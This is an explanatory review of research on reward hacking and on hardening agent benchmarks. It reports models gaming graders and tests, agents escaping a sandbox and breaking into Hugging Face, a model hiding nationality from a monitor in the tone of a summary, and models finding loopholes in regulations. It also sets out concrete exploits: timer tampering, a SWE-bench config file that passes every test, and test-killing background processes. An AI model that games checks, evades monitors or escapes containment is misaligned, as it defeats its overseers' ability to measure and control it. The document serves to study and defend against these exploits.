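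Even a deliberate search can miss an exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes a KernelBench task where an attacker can raise the reported speed-up by slowing down the reference program. A model told to cheat never found this exploit in 49 attempts. Models that could read the grader's code found it twice, once with a reported speed-up of 93,862. Checking the kernel's time against a physical minimum could miss the exploit, because the kernel's own time may be plausible.

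Forty-nine failed attacks are weak evidence that an environment can't be exploited, because Qwen3-4B learned an exploit it had at first attempted in fewer than one in a thousand answers.

The Terminal Wrench dataset, from the same researchers as the hacker-fixer loop, came from a test of how common such openings are in 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests without solving the tasks, and did not show them the test code. The models managed this on 323 tasks, or 16%. A judging model classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as exploits, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 exploited tasks by hand. The published dataset contains the 323 tasks and 3,632 exploit runs.

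In one of these tasks, the agent had to write a script that diagnoses disks from raw readings. The test files had names such as "failing_hdd", so the agent's script looked only at the names. Another task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and agents found three separate ways to fake it, so blocking one still leaves the other two.

The 16% is a minimum because the audit missed some exploits. For later experiments, the researchers used 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which each task has its own tests. The audit had found exploits on 28 of these tasks (36%). Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, with three new attempts per task, found exploits on 47%.

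### Attack, repair and check

The hacker-fixer loop automates the search for exploits and the repairs. It uses three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it can't solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts, and the later ones start with summaries of what failed before.
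2. The fixer reads the successful attack and the grader's code, then edits a copy of the tests or the environment to block the attack. It can't change the task's instructions. If it considers the attack an honest solution, it can mark it as one and leave the grader alone.
3. The solver attempts the repaired task once. If it passes, the repair stays. If not, the loop discards the repair, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

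The loop runs for up to ten rounds and stops early if all three of the hacker's attempts in a round fail. This test is lenient, because a hacker with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all three about half the time. On KernelBench, the simplest version of the loop stopped after two rounds because its hacker found nothing more. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the repaired grader and succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before the repairs.

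### Sharing repairs and reading the grader

Two additions made the loop much more effective. The first is a shared pool of repairs. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same grading code, so an attack on its timer works on every task. Without the pool, 100 fixers would each have to write the same repair. With it, a fixer can share any repair that doesn't depend on its own task. When new repairs arrive, the other tasks skip their next attack while their fixers merge the changes. No task can skip two attacks in a row, because it would then stop contributing exploits.

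Fixers on 45 tasks added 171 repairs to the pool. The final grader for the matrix-multiplication task contained 15 of them, all from 13 other tasks. One repair runs the reference and the submitted kernel in separate processes, which makes it harder for the kernel to slow the reference down. Another makes the random test inputs impossible to predict.

The second addition lets the hacker read the grader's code, which ordinary agents can't do during an evaluation. This helps a weak hacker find exploits that a stronger one might find without the code. After eight rounds, the hacker loses this access, so it makes its last attacks without access to the code, as an ordinary agent would.

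The hacker and the fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. To test the repaired graders, the researchers used two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which could see the grader. In one test, the attackers received descriptions of 15 publicly reported exploits that the loop had never seen. In the other, they had to devise their own exploits. An attack counted as successful if the grader accepted the kernel and reported a speed-up of at least 12x.

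| Version of the loop | Gemini, published exploits | Gemini, own ideas | Opus, published exploits | Opus, own ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 62 | 76 | 44 | 61 |
| Neither addition | 52 | 20 | 44 | 61 |
| Shared pool only | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Access to the grader only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both additions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Share of attacks on KernelBench's matrix-multiplication task that succeeded (%). The last row includes a later correction for honest kernels, described below, which did not change its figures.*

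Defences built with a weaker model therefore held against stronger ones. Either addition to the loop alone removed most of the successful attacks, and both together removed all of them.

### What zero successful attacks leaves open

The attackers wrote their kernels once, and the researchers scored the same kernels against every version of the grader. This is a fair test of an agent that submits its work and never learns the result. The test did not include an attacker that, like a model in training, sees its results and can keep trying variations until one gets through.

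The threshold of 12 also excludes exploits that bring a modest gain. The researchers chose 12 instead of 10 to leave out a few kernels that compute at lower precision, which they consider arguably legitimate. Lower precision was the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench.

All the final scores come from the matrix-multiplication task. Using one task is reasonable for the 11 published exploits that target the shared timing and checking code. The other four depend on features of specific tasks, such as a result that is almost always zero, so the 0% is weak evidence about them.

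The loop's own hacker did not run out of new exploits in 14 rounds, a count that includes the rounds spent merging repairs, but the outside attackers had stopped succeeding by round 8. The repaired grader probably still had flaws that an attacker without access to its code was unlikely to find.

### Why varied tasks are harder to protect

On Terminal Bench, the loop achieved much less. The researchers collected eight documented exploits discovered by people and had Gemini 3.1 Pro try each one once on each of the 77 tasks. The defences reduced its success rate from 50% to 39%, and from 39% to 17% when Gemini had to find its own exploits. They again worked against a stronger model, but only partly.

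All eight documented exploits succeeded less often on the repaired tasks, though no single drop is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. At least one of the eight still worked on 92% of those tasks.

KernelBench has one grader that makes the same few checks on every task, so each repair strengthens all the tasks, and 100 hackers search the same code for flaws. Terminal Bench tasks share only some standard test scripts, so the pool can protect only those. The checks specific to each task have to be repaired one at a time, after a much smaller search for flaws.

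The documented exploits also target a weakness in how Terminal Bench runs its tasks. The tests run in the same container as the agent, usually with the same permissions, so an agent can tamper with programs that the tests rely on. The most successful exploit leaves a program running that interferes with the tests once they start. It worked in 87% of attacks before the repairs and 73% afterwards.

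| Version of the loop | Documented exploits (%) | Own exploits (%) | Honest attempts accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 51.6 | 42.3 | 79.2 |
| Shared pool only | 56.2 | 22.3 | 77.0 |
| Access to the grader only | 45.9 | 24.0 | 72.6 |
| Both additions | 39.5 | 16.9 | 64.8 |

*Results on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. The first row combines the attempts from three experiments, so it differs slightly from the figures for the main experiment.*

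With the pool alone, documented exploits became more successful. The increase is within the margin of error in these figures, but it is larger and statistically significant once a judging model removes honest solutions from the count. The researchers suggest that the fixers didn't defend against this kind of attack because a hacker without access to the grader never tried it. The fixers' other repairs also added scripts that the attacks could use, so hardening against one kind of exploit can make another easier.

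Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing the grader. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but no test inside the container can distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion.

### Repairs that reject honest work

A grader can reach an attack success rate of zero by rejecting everything, which the solver is meant to prevent. To save time, the KernelBench experiment checked each repair with the benchmark's reference program instead of a solver. Some repairs blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, which the task's instructions recommend, but the reference program still passed because it never uses that function.

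The final grader rejected every attack, but also every honest kernel from both Gemini and Claude. One fixer had corrected this problem in round 11, and the grader then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest kernels but only 22% of Claude's. Claude's rate was lower because another repair broke kernels that manage their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library, as Claude's often do. An over-strict rule can therefore distort a comparison between models by penalising the way one of them writes honest kernels. In the next two rounds, fixers copied the repair that had caused the original problem back in from the pool, so the pool can spread mistakes as well as defences.

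After the loop finished, the researchers showed a fixer one honest kernel that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two rules. Acceptance rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and attack success stayed at zero. When the researchers applied the same correction to the grader from round 5 instead, honest kernels passed again, but so did 61% of the attacks that Gemini had devised itself. At that stage, the rules that blocked honest work were also blocking many of the exploits.

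The main Terminal Bench experiment did use a solver, but the share of honest attempts that the graders accepted still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to debug a program for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients with a reference. The test stops agents from passing by merely setting a flag that reports success, but it also rejects a program that adds regularisation, a common way to keep a model from fitting noise.

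One successful run by the solver shows only that at least one honest solution still works. A repair that rejects one honest solution in ten will pass this check nine times out of ten. If five such repairs reject solutions independently, only about 59% of honest solutions will still be accepted.

The researchers' Terminal Bench figures don't fit their conclusion that the loop preserves honest performance. Success with the documented exploits fell by 11.0 percentage points, and honest acceptance fell by 10.9. After the judging model removed honest solutions from the count of attacks, the drop in exploit success was only 6.5 points. The result for Gemini's own exploits is much better evidence of a real defence, since their success rate fell by more than half, while honest acceptance fell by about a seventh.

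### An audit of ten benchmarks

Terminal Bench is not unusually weak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark produces its scores, searches the code for eight kinds of flaw, and then builds an exploit. The exploit must go through the official evaluation and use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run.

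BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. These scores show that such exploits are possible, but they don't measure how often agents use them. On Terminal Bench 2.0, BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly all 89 tasks, while models that couldn't read the tests had found exploits on only 13.

The SWE-bench exploit works because the benchmark's restriction is too narrow. Before scoring, SWE-bench restores its listed test files, much as ImpossibleBench undid edits to its tests. But it leaves new files in place, and the testing software automatically loads one kind of configuration file, so nine lines in a new file of that kind can mark every test as passed. Other exploits need no tampering. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, one fixed answer that lists the numbers up to 999 and words such as "yes" and "no" satisfies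 the text matching on many tasks.

Wang and colleagues found many errors in scoring logic, but these usually affected only some tasks, whereas a failure to separate the agent from the grader often exposed a whole benchmark. The type of flaw also determined which repairs lasted. One round of repairs almost always stopped the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Most tasks on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench were still exploitable. Wang and colleagues argue that such flaws are design choices, which a code patch can't undo.

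They continued with the four benchmarks where the first repairs had held up best. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The same coding tool attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so unlike the hacker-fixer experiments, these results don't include a test against a different, stronger attacker. The repair loop also has no solver, so some of the fall could come from graders that reject honest work more often.

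Some flaws are easy to find before release. Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that gives only empty answers, since any task on which it scores above zero has a faulty grader. Their checklist also advises developers to run the grader outside the agent's container, which would have removed the flaw behind many of the exploits.

### When the container fails

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents got past barriers meant to keep them from contacting each other or the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, not in stealing answers. According to METR,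 the agents already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI wasn't doing. OpenAI's technical report that August puts more weight on the search for solutions online. Many of the agents also had tasks that may be impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

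Hidden tests and separate graders work only as long as the agent stays within its intended environment. OpenAI had found and closed one opening in early July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were using another, much as BenchJack found new exploits in patched benchmarks. OpenAI now recommends using several independent controls and not treating any single one as fully robust. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts fail together once in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. In July, weaknesses in one shared service undermined both barriers.

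Designers can also reduce what an agent gains by escaping. Removing impossible tasks, or letting agents report them and stop, as some did in ImpossibleBench, would give agents one less reason to try to escape. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Because the system prompt and software changed together, the comparison can't show how much the prompt contributed.

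## Experiments on goals that no rule can check

Most of the repairs described so far could be checked against a standard. A kernel has to return the right numbers, and a solver can show whether a repaired task still accepts honest work. But a constraint can exclude only what its designer can describe. Osei could list every exploit in a small grid, but a lawyer drafting a tax rule can't list every way around it. Everitt and colleagues proved how badly an agent can do when the designer can't rule anything out.

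### Three situations

The easiest situation is one where the designer can check the goal and the exploit targets the measurement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from software that reviews commercial contracts. Agents found files left over from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers from them. They passed all 47 cases, while the same system passed 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. Restricting access to the files removes this exploit completely, and an admissibility rule could void any run that opens them. Capping the reward for each case does nothing, because a copied answer earns the same as an honest one.

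Knowing the highest possible honest score can still expose the copying. By accident, one of the 47 cases could be passed only by reporting a full stop as a fatal violation. No honest reviewer would do that, so the highest honest score was 46, and a perfect score meant that something was wrong. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. As with a physical floor in GPU programming, a result beyond the limit triggers an investigation.

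In other tasks, the designer can check only some of the requirements. Wahi used a language model to rate code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the rating guide with a placeholder. The model then returned prose without ratings, the software filled in a 3 for every rating, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. An admissibility rule that rejects output without ratings stops this, but it can't show whether a properly formatted rating is right. Hidden tests also protect the checkable requirements. If a grader adds up speed and readability, a cap on the speed score limits how much unreadable code can gain from being fast.

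The hardest goals are matters of judgement, such as good advice or the purpose of a law. The medical adviser that learned to agree with its patients is an example. Access restrictions can still keep an agent from tampering with the judge, rules can ban known tactics, and a cap can limit the reward for extreme scores, but none of these measures can establish that the advice is good.

### A higher pass rate from the judge's vocabulary

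Wahi's contract software also produced an exploit of this last kind. An optimiser repeatedly rewrites the prompt of an agent that checks clauses against company policy. The software compares the agent's verdict and flagged passage with a human reviewer's, and a judging model then decides whether the agent's explanation agrees with the reviewer's.

The judge depended too much on wording. It once failed an agent that had correctly flagged a revenue target in a services agreement, because the explanation lacked a standard phrase. The optimiser exploited the same weakness by prompting the agent to open every explanation with boilerplate full of the judge's preferred terms. This prompt change caused the jump in the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no gain in precision.

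The size of the jump is uncertain. Wahi doesn't report how many cases each rate is based on, each rate comes from a single run, and most of the ten test suites have fewer than 20 cases. The two rates may also come from different sets of cases, because the only set size up to 100 that could give both percentages is 65, and no suite has 65 cases.

Capping the score would not have stopped the exploit. The judge only passes or fails each explanation, so the score already has a maximum, and an explanation padded with the right words reaches it. Lowering the reward for a pass would reduce it as much for good explanations as for padded ones.

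A hidden answer key would have failed too, because an optimiser can learn which words the judge favours from its verdicts, without seeing any reviewer's explanation. The boilerplate should also work on new cases, because the same judge scores them. Wahi argues more generally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that new inputs can reveal that a system has memorised cases but can miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. The contract software warns of overfitting when the pass rate rises on training cases but not on held-out ones, and here it would probably have risen on both.

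Once somebody noticed the boilerplate, a rule against it would stop this version of the exploit, but the optimiser could then scatter the same words through the text. Comparing the score with a second measurement, precision at finding defects, reveals the exploit because the vocabulary doesn't affect that precision.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Laws also have a gap between wording and purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning leads a model to exploit this gap. Of the 72 simulated environments they built, 32 use real regulations with documented loopholes, without the amendments that later closed them. Another 20 are set in realistic institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those same rules to fictional worlds.

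The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the points on offer, then writes a plan. Its prompt doesn't mention loopholes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash works out which actions the plan involves, simulates the outcome and counts the points. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, Gemini writes a new rule against it, which appears in the next prompt. Each environment runs for ten rounds of six plans.

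In the airline environment, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. One plan was to buy "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. The plan also included travelling with only carry-on luggage, because checked bags go on to the final destination, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. It matched nine of the ten known amendments.

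A plan that breaks a current rule earns no training reward. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the previous best score, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the valid plans in that round. The reward therefore can't exceed 2, however many points the plan collects in the simulation. This cap preserves the ranking, so a loophole that collects more points still earns a higher reward than one that collects fewer.

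| Method | Historical (%) | Planted, realistic (%) | Planted, fictional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| 60 plans without training or new rules | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with new rules | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

*Share of known loopholes rediscovered, from Liu and colleagues. Each amendment counts as one loophole.*

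Training helped on the historical rules, but sampling 60 plans from the untrained model already found more than half of the known loopholes. In the fictional worlds, sampling did better than training. The study is therefore stronger evidence that language models readily produce plans that exploit loopholes than that reinforcement learning is needed to find them. The real loopholes are public, so Qwen's training data may have included them. This is less likely to explain the results in the fictional worlds, where the trained model still found about half of the loopholes.

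### What successive repairs achieved

Adding rules limited the scores but did not end the search for loopholes. Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical runs to 100 rounds. Most reached their best score early, but new loopholes kept appearing. The airline run ended with 54 accumulated rules and 65 distinct loopholes, and a run on drug patents ended with 58 rules and 64 loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that many repairs blocked the visible way of earning points but left the underlying mechanism in place. Later plans followed the wording of the new rules while using the same mechanism.

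The repairs may have become too strict by the end. In the last round, the pass rate, apparently the share of plans that satisfied every rule, was 0% in four of the five environments and 17% in the other. Either the rules had blocked the loopholes, or no plan could satisfy them. The hacker-fixer loop used a solver to distinguish these cases, but Liu and colleagues don't describe a similar check with honest plans.

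Some of the generated repairs were sensible. In the drug-patent run, the first new rule stopped companies from repeatedly delaying a cheaper competitor by 30 months, as the US Congress did in 2003. Later rules restricted paying competitors to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Others resembled reforms that Congress has considered but not passed. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such searches to test a draft law, with experts checking each supposed loophole.

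Changing the reward or the training method had a limited effect. Multiplying every penalty by 20 delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed the share of loopholes that the model eventually found. In three environments, making the model's sampling less random reduced that share from 70% to 57%. KL penalties left it between 67% and 73%.

The model was also poor at recognising its own exploits. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% on average, missing many that depended on vague procedures or on how several institutions interact. Refusals gave little protection because the model often refused a direct request to hack the system, but almost never refused to seek points in the same environment.

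### Who decides what counts as a loophole

All the shares above depend on Gemini's judgement of whether a plan exploits the weakness that a known amendment closes. To check that judgement, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments. They agreed with each other on 83 pairs, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini agreed with the final labels on 93 pairs.

These errors could move the results in either direction. The annotators rejected three of the 50 pairs that Gemini called matches, because the plans did what the amendment required. One of these plans removed pre-ticked consent boxes, and Gemini matched it to a rule that bans such boxes. The annotators also accepted four of the 50 pairs that Gemini rejected, an error rate of 8%. This rate matters more when the judge compares one amendment with many plans. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least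 one missed match would be $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57%. The true share of rediscovered loopholes could therefore be higher than 61%.

New loopholes are a bigger problem, because there is no amendment to compare them with. Among the distinct strategies from training, 12.8% in the historical environments and 34.2% in the realistic planted ones matched no known amendment. Liu and colleagues treat these as possible discoveries, but a legitimate plan would also match no amendment. Gemini rates how feasible and harmful the strategies are, so the evidence for new loopholes depends on one model's ratings. The same model also simulates the outcomes and writes the repairs.

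### Splitting the goal into checkable parts

A designer can reduce this dependence on judgement by turning as much of the goal as possible into facts that a program can check. Wahi's contract software now runs fixed checks on every proposed prompt change. The checks reject any change that adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files or breaks the output format, even if a judging model approves it. The software then reruns the cases and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate.

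Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, these gates stopped 13 changes. Six had passed both the fixed checks and the judging model's review but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. There was no comparison run, so it is unclear how much the gates improved the final prompts. The gates would probably have let the vocabulary exploit through, since it raised the pass rate. To stop it, the software would also have to require an improvement in precision.

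Suppose a prompt change sets a maximum contract length of 24 months. The instruction is sound if the number comes from company policy, but it overfits if the optimiser inferred the number from three cases that happened to fail. The wording could be the same either way, so Wahi leaves this decision to the judging model.

Caps on scores can help with judgement when they depend on a fact. Wahi's code judge gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it kept using up memory until it crashed, while a human expert gave it 1. Wahi added caps for such defects to the judge's instructions, but agreement with the reference scores was no higher than at the start. The next proposal is a mandatory cap, which would limit the robustness score to 2 if one model finds a serious memory leak and another verifies it. Wahi has not tested this design. It would still rely on a model to establish that there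 is a leak, unless a program can detect it.

One format constraint did seem to help. When Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score, the judge matched the reference scores on 28 of 54 code directories, compared with 25 at the start and 23 in the previous round. A gain of three to five directories is weak evidence, and another model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

### Evaluators that change with the policy

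An evaluator that keeps learning may stop rewarding exploits that once worked. The hacker-fixer loop achieved this for GPU kernels, and the growing list of rules in the regulatory environments is a simpler version. But each repair requires recognising the exploit first. A program can check a kernel's output against the correct values, while the regulatory environments relied on Gemini to recognise loopholes.

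The policy also gets information more easily than the evaluator does. Every attempt gives the policy another score to learn from, but the evaluator depends on people for new evidence about what they want. Without that evidence, the policy and the evaluator can adapt to each other and both move away from the intended objective.

An evaluator can overfit as well. Wahi tuned a code judge on 15 directories until it matched human scores on 80% of them. On all 54 directories, it matched only 51.9% of the reference scores. If the 54 include those 15, it matched about 41% of the rest. A changing evaluator therefore needs regular human labels on cases that neither it nor the policy has trained on.

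Repeated feedback creates a similar risk. In Wahi's system, an optimiser can revise a rejected change up to three times, and it retains the judge's earlier objections. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better than the first version, or it may only be better at passing the judge. The limit on attempts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Approving actions before their outcomes are known

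Instead of improving the evaluator's judgement of results, a developer can stop results from shaping the agent's earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that does this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) credits it only with

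$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers promising.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming task, then writes code and earns reward when the code passes those tests. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on how much they cover. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code earns 1 point on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Without discounting, ordinary training favours easy tests because it credits them with 2 points and thorough ones with 1.6, while MONA credits both with 1 point.

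Across ten runs per method, the model learned to write trivial tests under ordinary training. It scored well on those tests, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality ones. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

In another experiment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions.

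This protection depends on denying the overseer access to the outcomes of actions. Farquhar and colleagues tested an approval score based on running a frozen copy of the model to the end of the task. The trained model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

MONA has no effect on exploits that need only one step. Boilerplate in an explanation wins the judge's approval at once, so the incentive to write it would remain. For the regulatory plans, an overseer could approve each plan in advance instead of rewarding its simulated points. That would remove the reward for benefits the overseer doesn't foresee, but an overseer who mistook the airline plan for ordinary thrift would still approve it. MONA therefore needs a separate way to detect bad individual steps.

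The experiments also don't test human approval, because the approval came from language models or, in a small grid world, from a calculated value function. The language-model tasks had only two steps each. MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, such as a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025.

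### Appeals, confessions and audits

A more elaborate approach would organise training somewhat like a legal system, on the assumption that any single judge can be wrong. An agent could appeal against an impossible task or a faulty grader, with evidence that a separate judge can check, such as proof that a required file is missing. After each run, the agent would report any exploits it had used, and the grader would independently write a report. A better-resourced judge would settle disagreements between the two, and people would decide the hardest cases.

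To discourage frivolous appeals, the agent would state the probability $s$ that its appeal will succeed and lose $(1-s)^2$ points if it does and $s^2$ if it doesn't. If the real chance is $p$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s = p$. An agent with a 20% chance loses 0.16 points on average if it states 20%, and 0.65 if it states 90%. This rule rewards accurate predictions of the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. If the higher judge prefers the same vocabulary as the lower one, the agent learns to predict that preference.

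The complete design is speculative, but ImpossibleBench tested something close to an appeal. It gave models the option to flag a faulty task and stop, which sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating. Anyone could check the contradictions in those tasks, but it would take judgement to decide an appeal claiming that a judge had misunderstood good advice.

The reward for admitting an exploit has to stay separate from the reward for the task, or the agent might learn to commit exploits so that it can report them. Random audits would cover runs where neither the agent nor the grader reports an exploit. If 300 runs contain the same exploit and auditors check 1% of all runs, they have about a 95% chance of examining at least one of the 300. To recognise the exploit, they need people or measurements that don't share the grader's errors.
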